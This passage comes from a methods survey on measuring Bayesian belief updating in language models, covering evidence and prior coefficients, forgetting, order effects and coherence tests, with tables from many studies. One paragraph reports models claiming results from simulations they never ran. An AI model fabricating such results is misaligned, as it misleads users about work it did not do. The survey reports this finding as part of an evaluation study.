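Here a is the prior coefficient and b is the evidence coefficient. Both are 1 for an ideal observer. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio raised to the power b, multiplied by the prior odds raised to the power a. With b = 0.5, for example, evidence that favours a claim by 16 to 1 counts as if it favoured it by 4 to 1.

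The model gives the evidence too little weight if *b* is below 1 and too much if *b* is above 1. If *b* is negative, the model moves against the evidence. Similarly, the model gives its prior too little weight if *a* is below 1, which is known as base-rate neglect, and too much if *a* is above 1. Base-rate neglect can produce overreaction by itself. If the prior favours a claim and the evidence opposes it, a model with a low *a* moves further than the ideal observer even when *b* is 1.

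The coefficients vary widely between tasks. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) analyses a human experiment in which a was 0.681 and b was 2.196, so people gave the prior too little weight and the evidence more than twice the correct weight. Edwards's students, by contrast, had evidence coefficients below 1 with the 70/30 bags.

### Why one answer cannot separate them

Suppose 70% of the parts in a batch are faulty. An inspector who is right 80% of the time examines one part and passes it. What is the probability that the part is faulty?

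The prior log-odds are 0.85. A pass is four times as probable for a sound part as for a faulty one, so the log likelihood ratio is −1.39. The ideal observer adds the two and gets −0.54, which is a credence of 0.37. A model answers 0.20, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Putting these numbers into the regression gives

b = 1 + 0.61a

If the model counted the prior in full, its evidence coefficient is 1.61. If it counted only half of the prior, b is 1.31. If it ignored the batch altogether, b is 1, and the model has simply repeated the inspector's error rate. All three accounts fit the answer perfectly, and they differ in what they predict for other trials:

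| Trial | a = 1, b = 1.61 | a = 0.5, b = 1.31 | a = 0, b = 1 | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% faulty, inspector passes the part | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 30% faulty, inspector rejects it | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 70% faulty, inspector rejects it | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50% faulty, inspector passes it | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% faulty, inspector is right half the time and passes it | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

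The trial with a 30% batch doesn't help because it is a mirror image of the original, but it can reveal a standing preference for one answer. A model that gives 0.75 there instead of 0.80 leans towards "sound" whatever the evidence. Testers usually add a constant to the regression to absorb this lean.

Letting the inspector reject a part from the 70% batch separates the three accounts, but this trial could mislead if used alone. A model with a = 0.5 and b = 1.31 answers 0.90, as the ideal observer does, because the excess weight on the evidence makes up for the missing weight on the prior. A tester who ran only trials in which prior and evidence agree could mistake this model for an unbiased one.

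Two answers from the same batch, one after a pass and one after a rejection, are enough to solve for both coefficients. Answers of 0.20 and 0.90 give a = 0.48 and b = 1.29, while answers of 0.20 and 0.95 give a = 0.92 and b = 1.56. Changing one answer by five points, a single step for a model that rounds to the nearest 5%, therefore changes the estimate from severe base-rate neglect to almost none. A question about the useless inspector separates these two cases by more percentage points, but a model may treat a question about an inspector who guesses as a trick. In practice, the tester needs dozens of trials in which the prior and the evidence vary independently.

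If the tester asks the model for its prior instead of stating one, random error in the model's answer pulls the estimate of a towards zero, which looks like base-rate neglect. When the true prior log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across trials and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a model that gives its prior full weight will appear to have a = 0.8. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* deals with a similar problem by using the actual prior as an instrument, so that the regression uses only the part of the reported prior that the actual prior can predict.

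Some researchers report a correlation instead of coefficients. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) correlates the change in a model's log-odds about an opponent (for example, about which card a poker player holds) with the log likelihood ratio of the opponent's last move. The correlation shows whether stronger evidence moves the model further. It cannot show underreaction, because a model whose updates were all half the correct size would still have a perfect correlation.

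Coefficients also describe a model only under a particular prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that the larger models changed their inferences substantially when instructed to follow Grether's rule with different coefficients. Models still departed from Bayes' rule when instructed to follow it.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

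The regression assumes that b is the same for very weak evidence as for very strong evidence. Edwards's results had already cast doubt on that for people, and Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested a much wider range of strengths in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 participants about two decks, a green one with more spades than diamonds and a purple one with more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card from an unknown deck and estimated the probability of each deck. The decks ranged from lopsided to almost balanced. Nearly everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but they adjusted too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

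An earlier working paper from the same project, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), fits a curve to the answers for 16 strengths. If S is the true log likelihood ratio of a card, people behaved on average as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

Dividing this by S gives the evidence coefficient at each strength:

| Share of the majority suit in each deck | Ideal credence after one card | Credence on the fitted curve | Implied evidence coefficient |
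|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.91 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.29 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The coefficient crosses 1 at about 64%. A tester who used only 90% decks would measure 0.73, conclude that the participants underreact, and predict an answer of 0.54 after a card from a 55% deck. The participants would answer about 0.56, overreacting slightly relative to the correct 0.55. Reliance on strong signals probably explains why psychologists thought for so long that people generally underreact. In a survey of 21 papers and about 500 experimental conditions with evidence of this kind, no paper that showed people a single signal had used one weaker than 60%.

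Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can easily see which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. It therefore makes sense for them to shade their estimate of its strength towards a middling value, which leads them to overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prior between 1/4 and 1/2, with only modest base-rate neglect. It also appeared among 500 basketball fans who estimated a team's chances as a hypothetical game unfolded. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to those in the fourth.

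Language models may not share this curve, but if they did, the regression would not show it. A safer design crosses five priors with sources that are right 55%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, has each source agree with the claim in one trial and disagree in another at each prior, and estimates b separately for each source. That makes 40 trials before any repeats.

### Coins and forgetting

In a series of observations, each final credence becomes the next prior, so the prior coefficient applies repeatedly to old evidence. Base-rate neglect therefore makes a model gradually discount earlier observations. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the latest chip counts in full, the one before it counts half and the one before that a quarter. Such a model could draw any number of red chips from a 70/30 bag without its credence ever passing 0.85.

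Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured forgetting of this sort in small open models. Across 50 phrasings of an unfinished sentence about a coin toss, every model's token probabilities favoured heads over tails. When the sentence also stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated rate. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. Including example tosses in the prompt worked better than stating the rate. Three tosses brought the models noticeably closer to the coin's true rate, although some difference remained even after 100.

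To study the updates, the researchers showed the models 100 tosses of a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25% of the time afterwards. They compared the models' running predictions with those of an observer that counts heads and tails, multiplying both counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller γ, older tosses count for less, and the combined weight of all tosses is at most that of 1/(1 − γ) new ones.

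| Model | Best-fitting γ | Equivalent number of fresh tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-trained | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their error comes from bad priors. This is hard to reconcile with the table. A model whose forecast rests on the equivalent of two tosses uses far less evidence than an observer that uses all hundred, and no choice of prior would correct that. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction training generally shortens memory, which is true of Gemma and Llama but not of Mistral.

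A γ below 1 is also hard to read as a fault because the coin did change halfway through, and an ideal observer who expected changes would discount old tosses too. A γ of 1 is correct only for an observer who is sure that the coin stays the same. Testing the models on a fixed coin, and stating in the prompt that it is fixed, would show whether they discount old tosses when nothing justifies it.

BayesBench used coins with a fixed chance of heads. Samanta and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. As tosses accumulated, the models' predictions for coins with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of heads moved apart, more clearly in larger models. The larger models overshot, while the small models tended to stay too close to 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's predictions differed from the ideal observer's by an average of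 7 to 25 percentage points, depending on the coin.

Part of that distance comes from how the tosses were grouped into messages. The 3-billion Qwen model was off by 26 points on average when each toss arrived in its own message, by 15 or 16 when five or ten arrived together, and by 18 when all hundred arrived at once. The coin was the same in each condition, so about ten points of the apparent bias depended on the format.

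In the film test, the model received up to 50 ratings from one viewer, judged which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the rating of one more film. Larger models came closer to the ideal observer's answer about the viewer's type. Between the smallest and largest Llama, the total variation distance from that answer fell from 0.61 to 0.45. But the distance for the predicted rating rose from 0.28 to 0.53. As with the coin, the largest Llama may have been naming the most likely outcome instead of reporting its credence.

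The two coin studies differ on whether the errors come mainly from the updates or the priors, and both used small or mid-sized models from 2024 or earlier. More recent models can do much better on explicit problems. In the double-counting test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost exactly matched the correct weights for partly redundant reports.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to what an assistant does. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller chooses one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends a flight, learns which one the traveller preferred, and has to work out the traveller's tastes from these choices. There are 624 possible travellers, few enough for exact Bayesian inference.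 After each round, the researchers tested the model without feedback on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
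| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal observer | 58% | 81% |

The ideal observer gained 23 points over the last four rounds, while the eight models gained 4 on average. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) summarises performance as having "often plateaued after a single interaction", which is a fair description of five of the eight models. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than the human participants did, though this comparison is loose because the participants saw only 48 of the travellers. Extending the task to 30 rounds or asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

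The researchers then trained the three smallest models, one from each family, in two ways. In one, the model imitated an oracle that always knew the traveller's choice. In the other, it imitated the ideal observer, including its early mistakes. Imitating the ideal observer worked better, with Gemma reaching 76% after five rounds, against 61% with the oracle. Llama reached 75% against 62%, and Qwen 68% against 53%. This may be because the ideal observer's guesses are only as good as the evidence so far, so they give the model examples of being unsure, which the oracle's answers don't.

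The benefit carried over to tasks Gemma was not trained on. Its score rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. This makes it less likely that the model had only memorised how flights work. Another sign is that it became sensitive to the strength of evidence. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about a preference for low prices than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The original Gemma did not respond to this difference, but it did after either kind of training, and more so after training to imitate the ideal observer.

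Accuracy is still an indirect measure of belief. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the trained Gemma models for the source of their errors. They estimated each model's beliefs about the traveller using probes, which are simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity. They then calculated the best recommendation given those beliefs and compared it with the ideal observer's.

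The model that had imitated the ideal observer agreed with it in 84% of cases, and recommendations calculated from its decoded beliefs agreed in 86%, so the model was already using nearly all the information the probes could find. For the model that had imitated the oracle, the figures were 69% and 78%, so some of its wrong recommendations came from beliefs good enough to support the right one. Someone who saw only the choices would have attributed all the wrong recommendations to poor updating.

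Asking for beliefs directly can reduce this problem. Qiu and colleagues had the traveller ask "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and calculated recommendations from the models' replies. These recommendations were generally better than the ones the models made themselves. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) applies the idea to training, where the model can learn to write out the Bayesian teacher's beliefs as well as its actions. In a word-guessing game, for example, these beliefs can be a verdict on every remaining candidate.

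### Human forecasters as the reference

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a newspaper headline, so a tester can instead measure how much well-informed people changed their probability estimates when the news came out, and use that change as the standard for the AI's update.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. The researchers treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched the preceding week's news for the item most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-headline pairs. Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10 as of the question's date, then another as of the news item's date, this time with the headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's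 confidence with the change in the human forecast over the same period. Scoring against the final outcome would have been unfair, because a forecaster who goes from 60% to 65% on mildly good news has updated well even if the event never happens.

The models responded too little. The direction of their response (up, down or unchanged) also matched the human one in only 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing among the three options would match in a third. The models did better when asked directly which way the forecast should move than when they had to express the direction through two separate numbers. When asked directly, the best model was right 49% of the time.

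When the models were given every headline since the start date instead of only the latest, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and stayed at about 25% for the smallest. The two larger models more often indicated a change where people had made none.

These figures probably exaggerate the models' failings. Any change in a human forecast counted, but a model's change counted only if it moved at least one full step on a ten-point scale. Human forecasters could also read whole articles and everything else published in the meantime, while the model had only a headline. The comparison of the sizes of the changes is even less exact, because the study converts human probabilities with a formula that turns certainty into 0.73, while the models' scale runs up to 1.

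Yuan and colleagues tested only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how far today's leading models move compared with people. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested larger models on a related question. Four models forecast 150 events with and without ten news extracts that predated each question, and the researchers scored the forecasts against what happened. With the news, GPT-5's correct answers rose from 94 to 99, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 95 to 92, GPT-4.1's from 99 to 94 and DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 88.

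Those changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the individual errors are informative. One model correctly predicted that tariffs on China would not pass 150% by the end of June, then switched to yes after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. Another was asked whether MATS, an academic programme, would open applications in March, but it read about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered about that instead. An evidence coefficient would count the second error as a response to evidence, even though the model was answering a different question.

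### Learning rates from choices

Sometimes a tester sees only what a system chooses and what it receives in return. A typical case is a bandit task, named after slot machines, in which the system repeatedly picks one of two options and sees whether it pays. Psychologists describe learning here with a running value for each option:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is positive when the outcome exceeds expectations and negative when it falls short of them. A learning rate of 0 leaves the value unchanged, and a rate of 1 replaces it with the latest outcome. To test for optimism, the tester allows separate rates for positive and negative surprises. If these are 0.4 and 0.1 and the value starts at 0.5, a payout of 1 raises it to 0.70, but a payout of 0 lowers it only to 0.45.

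The difference adds up. For an option that pays half the time, the value settles around the point where average gains and losses balance:

0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.8. The system would keep treating an even bet as a very good one, even with more experience.

The values are hidden, so the tester needs a rule that connects them to choices. The usual rule sets the log-odds of choosing option A equal to a sensitivity β times the value of A minus the value of the other option, with the subtraction done first. For any pair of learning rates and any β, the tester can replay the outcomes in order, calculate the probability of each choice the system made, and multiply these probabilities. The best-fitting learning rates and β are those that make this product largest.

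The learning rate and β are hard to tell apart early on. After one payout, a system with a rate of 0.4 and β = 2 and one with a rate of 0.2 and β = 4 both choose the paying option with probability 0.60. After two payouts, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.67, and the tester would need thousands of choices at that point to detect the difference. Longer sequences help, as does a recovery test, in which the tester simulates systems with known rates and checks that the fitting procedure recovers them.

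A habit of repeating the last choice can also mislead the tester. A system that sticks with an option after a loss looks as if it has a low learning rate for bad outcomes, even if it has learned from the loss. The tester should therefore add a term for repetition to the model and check whether the learning rates for good and bad outcomes still differ.

Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, applied this method to language models using three tasks from cognitive psychology. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. This asymmetry reversed for feedback about the option the model had not chosen, and disappeared when the task did not present the model as the one choosing. People show similar patterns. The models seemed to favour outcomes that made their own choices look good, rather than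 being optimistic in general, and whether they did so depended on how the task was framed.

Later researchers have fitted cognitive models to other kinds of choice. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* asks language models to teach a learner by choosing which link in a network to reveal. The study fits their choices with the same cognitive models that psychologists use for human teachers, which range from simple rules of thumb to a Bayesian model that infers what the learner is missing. Like the earlier work, it compares several possible rules by how well each predicts the next choice, though it does not estimate learning rates.

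When payouts are fixed, the ideal learning rate falls as evidence accumulates. An observer that follows Laplace's rule of succession moves its estimate toward each new outcome by 1/(n + 3) of the difference between them, where n is the number of earlier outcomes. This fraction starts at a third and falls below a tenth at the ninth outcome. A constant rate of 0.1 is therefore too slow for a new option and too fast for a familiar one. To judge whether a model learns too quickly, the tester has to compare its rate at each stage with this declining rate, or with a steadier one if the payouts can change.

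## Checking whether the model's own answers fit together

For most evidence outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio, but a tester can ask the model for its own prior, likelihoods (how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and if it is false) and posterior. Bayes' rule determines what the posterior should be given the other answers, so the tester can check for a mismatch without knowing the truth.

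### Four questions about a cough

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions about a patient with a cough, each in a new conversation:

- How probable is pneumonia? The model answers 20%.
- How probable is a high fever if a coughing patient has pneumonia? It answers 80%.
- How probable is a high fever if the patient does not have pneumonia? It answers 20%.
- The patient has a high fever. How probable is pneumonia now? It answers 35%.

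The stated likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. This turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into even odds, so the posterior should be 50%. The model's own answers therefore imply a log-odds increase of 1.39, but its credence rose by only 0.77. Its evidence coefficient relative to its own likelihoods is 0.77/1.39, or 0.55.

This looks like underreaction, but the mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the model had put the chance of fever in patients without pneumonia at 37%, a posterior of 35% would have been correct.

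A model can also pass one test of this kind and fail another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses the law of iterated expectation, which requires the prior to equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence. Suppose the model's earlier answers imply that 32% of coughing patients have a fever, and it puts pneumonia at 35% with a fever and 13% without one. The weighted average is 20%, the same as its prior, so the model passes this test even though its posterior after a fever is still inconsistent with its likelihoods.

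In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated which was the doctor, learned that one of the two people had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In at least 99% of trials, they put the share for nurses at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule requires certainty that the person who performed surgery is the doctor, whatever the prior.

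Claude gave a posterior of 100% every time when it had already estimated the shares, but its median posterior was 95% when it estimated them afterwards. The 0% estimate may have been a small number that Claude rounded, and then took literally only once it was in the conversation.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared answers from separate conversations with answers from a single one. They tested whether answers to forecasting questions followed three rules of probability: the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, a broad event is at least as probable as a narrower one within it, and two descriptions of the same event have the same probability. Someone who breaks these rules can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives rain 60% and no rain 50% should be willing to pay $1.10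 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and would lose 10 cents either way.

Across separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B. The models could evidently follow the rules when their earlier answers were in the context.

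A tester who asks every question in one conversation partly measures the model's ability to match numbers already in its context. Separate conversations are a better test of whether the same beliefs lie behind all the answers, but they add noise. The tester should therefore average the answers to each question over several calls before concluding that two answers conflict.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

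Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, summarised this kind of comparison in one score. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) uses pairs of rival claims, c₁ and c₂, because nobody could list every possible explanation of a piece of evidence x. Writing P(x | c) for the probability of x if c is true, the two updates are

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

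observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The BCC is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over many pairs and many pieces of evidence. It is 1 if the observed updates rise in exact proportion to the expected ones, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the material, which covers ten categories. Each has at least five claims, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories to place before the question, for a total of 6,460 comparisons. The researchers added up the log probabilities that a model gave to the words of each claim or piece of evidence, rather than asking it for percentages. They used separate copies of the model for priors, likelihoods and posteriors, so no answer could influence another.

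They tested five families of models. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
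| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models, the BCC correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of parameter count. But even the largest Qwen model updated in the opposite direction from the one its own likelihoods implied in about a quarter of cases.

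The slope is an evidence coefficient like the one in the log-odds regression, except that the likelihood ratios come from the model. It was below 1 for every model. This could not be detected from the BCC because the BCC is a correlation.

The low slopes may not reflect real underreaction. The likelihood is the probability of the exact wording of the evidence, so it can depend on small choices of phrasing as well as on content. Noise from phrasing in the expected update pulls the slope towards zero. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes where the evidence text was less probable, and suspect the cause is the wide gap in probability between the long evidence texts and the short claims.

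Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that this was because Fluri's measure was based on the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. Unlike Fluri and colleagues, they tested only pretrained models, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as assistants, with at most 15 billion parameters. Their trend may not hold for the assistants that people use.

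### When the stated likelihoods are wrong

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that making a model follow Bayes' rule often worsened its answers.

They measured incoherence by the information processing gap, the distance between a model's update and the Bayesian one. The idea comes from the economist Arnold Zellner. Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, treated updating as a process that takes in a prior and likelihoods and puts out a posterior. He showed that, on a particular measure of information, Bayes' rule puts out exactly as much as it takes in. Let q(h) be the posterior that the model states for hypothesis h, and b(h) the posterior calculated from its own prior and likelihoods. The gap in Zellner's framework is then

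gap = sum over all h of q(h) × log [q(h) / b(h)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors is zero only when they agree. For the patient with a cough, it is 0.35 × log(0.35/0.5) + 0.65 × log(0.65/0.5), or 0.046. A stated posterior of 65% would be an overreaction but would give the same divergence, so the tester still needs the log-odds to find the direction of the error.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that exact calculation does not help because the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

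In the pneumonia example, suppose hospital records show that 40% of coughing patients without pneumonia have a high fever, not 20% as the model said. If the model's other answers are accurate, the true likelihood ratio is 2 and the correct posterior is 33%. The model's direct answer of 35% was nearly right, while applying Bayes' rule to its stated likelihoods would have given 50%. The incoherence came from the wrong likelihood, so a tester who blamed the update would have replaced a nearly correct answer with a worse one.

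Overlapping evidence can have the same effect. If the model gives fever and chills a likelihood ratio of 4 each, multiplying them gives 16, but chills add little information once the fever is known. A direct answer may allow for this overlap even when the separate likelihoods do not. More generally, *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules (2026)* points out that Zellner's measure reflects how coherent an answer is with the prior and likelihoods, not how close it is to the truth.

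Stating the likelihoods in the prompt removes this ambiguity. Filbry and colleagues asked models to classify invented proteins into eight classes, and gave them the prior and every distribution they needed to interpret the results of six experiments. Without written reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from the correct ones after only a few experiments. These errors had to come from the updating, since the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods. With reasoning, the three newer open models that supported it came very close to the correct posteriors.

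The researchers also had the models play a version of Twenty Questions about animals, in which each model supplied its own likelihoods. Reasoning again brought the posteriors much closer to the Bayesian ones, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But when the protein problem became too complex to solve with a formula, the models correctly identified the need for a simulation, then reported results from simulations they had never run. Once it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved this version almost exactly. Coherence therefore depends on a model's settings and tools as well as the model itself, and a tester should report all three.

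### Changing the order of the evidence

Some self-consistency tests do not require likelihoods. An order test checks whether a model reaches the same final credence when the same evidence arrives in a different order. Besides chips, the test can use medical results that come back from the laboratory in random order. A feverish patient's daily temperatures are unsuitable because reordering them can turn a rise into a fall, which means something different.

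A prior coefficient below 1 is one cause of order effects. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the 70/30 bags, seeing a red chip and then a blue one leaves a credence of 0.40 that the bag is mostly red, while seeing blue and then red leaves 0.60. This is a recency effect, in which later items count for more than earlier ones. A primacy effect is the reverse.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports an order test on real biological findings. A typical hypothesis in its benchmark is that a particular drug lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, but withhold it from the model.

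To test the effect of position, the researchers put one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with the same neutral results in the same order around it. They subtracted the average log-odds for the three later positions from the log-odds for the first position. The table includes Ibis0, a set of models they made by training the open model Qwen3 on their benchmark. The "classifier" version outputs a number directly instead of writing one. The differences are in decibans, a unit equal to 0.23 in natural log-odds, and the last column converts them to percentage points for a credence near 50%.

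| Model | Advantage of first position (decibans) | Approximate effect near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +1.2 points |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | +1.0 point |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −1.6 points |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −1.6 points |

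All of these figures except GPT-5.6 Sol's are statistically distinguishable from zero, but those for the stronger models are small. Written reasoning shifted the figures for both Qwen3 and Ibis0 about half a deciban away from primacy. In Ibis0 without reasoning, the strong result had about as much effect in last place as in first, so comparing only those two of the four positions would have missed the unevenness.

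Another test paired a supporting result with an artificial copy that pointed the other way with equal strength. The log-odds change from the pair should equal the sum of the changes from each result alone. Qwen3 without reasoning missed by 7.5 decibans, which is a factor of nearly six in the odds. Claude Opus 5 missed by 1.55 decibans and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.26. This standard is less well justified than the one in the order test, because a reader who sees two contradictory results with otherwise identical details could reasonably suspect an error in one of them.

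The study's main results concern accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one in about three-quarters of pairs. But their probabilities were too low overall, and their squared errors were not significantly lower than those of a forecaster who always answers 50%.

Besides starting too low, the models moved too far on each new result. Igoe and colleagues calculated how much the actual log-odds that a hypothesis was true rose for each unit a model added to its own log-odds. This slope is 1 when updates are the right size and less than 1 when they are too large. It was 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning. The two commercial models fell in between.

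The Ibis0 classifier made the most accurate forecasts of all the models but also had the largest order effect, so accuracy did not guarantee consistency. A model can also pass an order test without using the evidence at all. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the traveller's earlier choices in the flight task, the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models did not change significantly. The original model's accuracy was also about the same in both orders, but only because it was near chance in both. An order test is therefore informative only alongside a check that the model responds to the evidence.

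Order effects also vary with how the evidence is presented. *Words Speak Louder Than Order (2026)* found primacy in Gemma 4 under every presentation tested, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold.

Asking a model for a judgment partway through the evidence can also change its final judgment. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, presented in either order. In half of the conditions, the model also rated the defendant's guilt between the two parts. Order strongly affected GPT-4o's final ratings and had a weaker effect on GPT-5.2's. Giving an intermediate rating also changed the final one. Instructions to think carefully or act as a legal expert did not reliably remove either effect. People who judged the same cases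 showed recency, giving higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last.

Whether people show primacy or recency can depend on whether they update their beliefs as the evidence arrives or only at the end. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026) found that the timing of the question produced opposite biases in models and people. A tester therefore cannot assume that a procedure that produces primacy in people will also produce it in a model.

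They also found stronger biases in newer models than in their predecessors. Bessis and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and Igoe and colleagues found almost no effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ too much to say which trend is general. For any particular model, the tester can run each order twice, once with questions after every item and once with a single question at the end. If the order effect reverses between the two methods, it is a response to the procedure and not a fixed preference for early or late evidence.

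### Beliefs held or dropped outright

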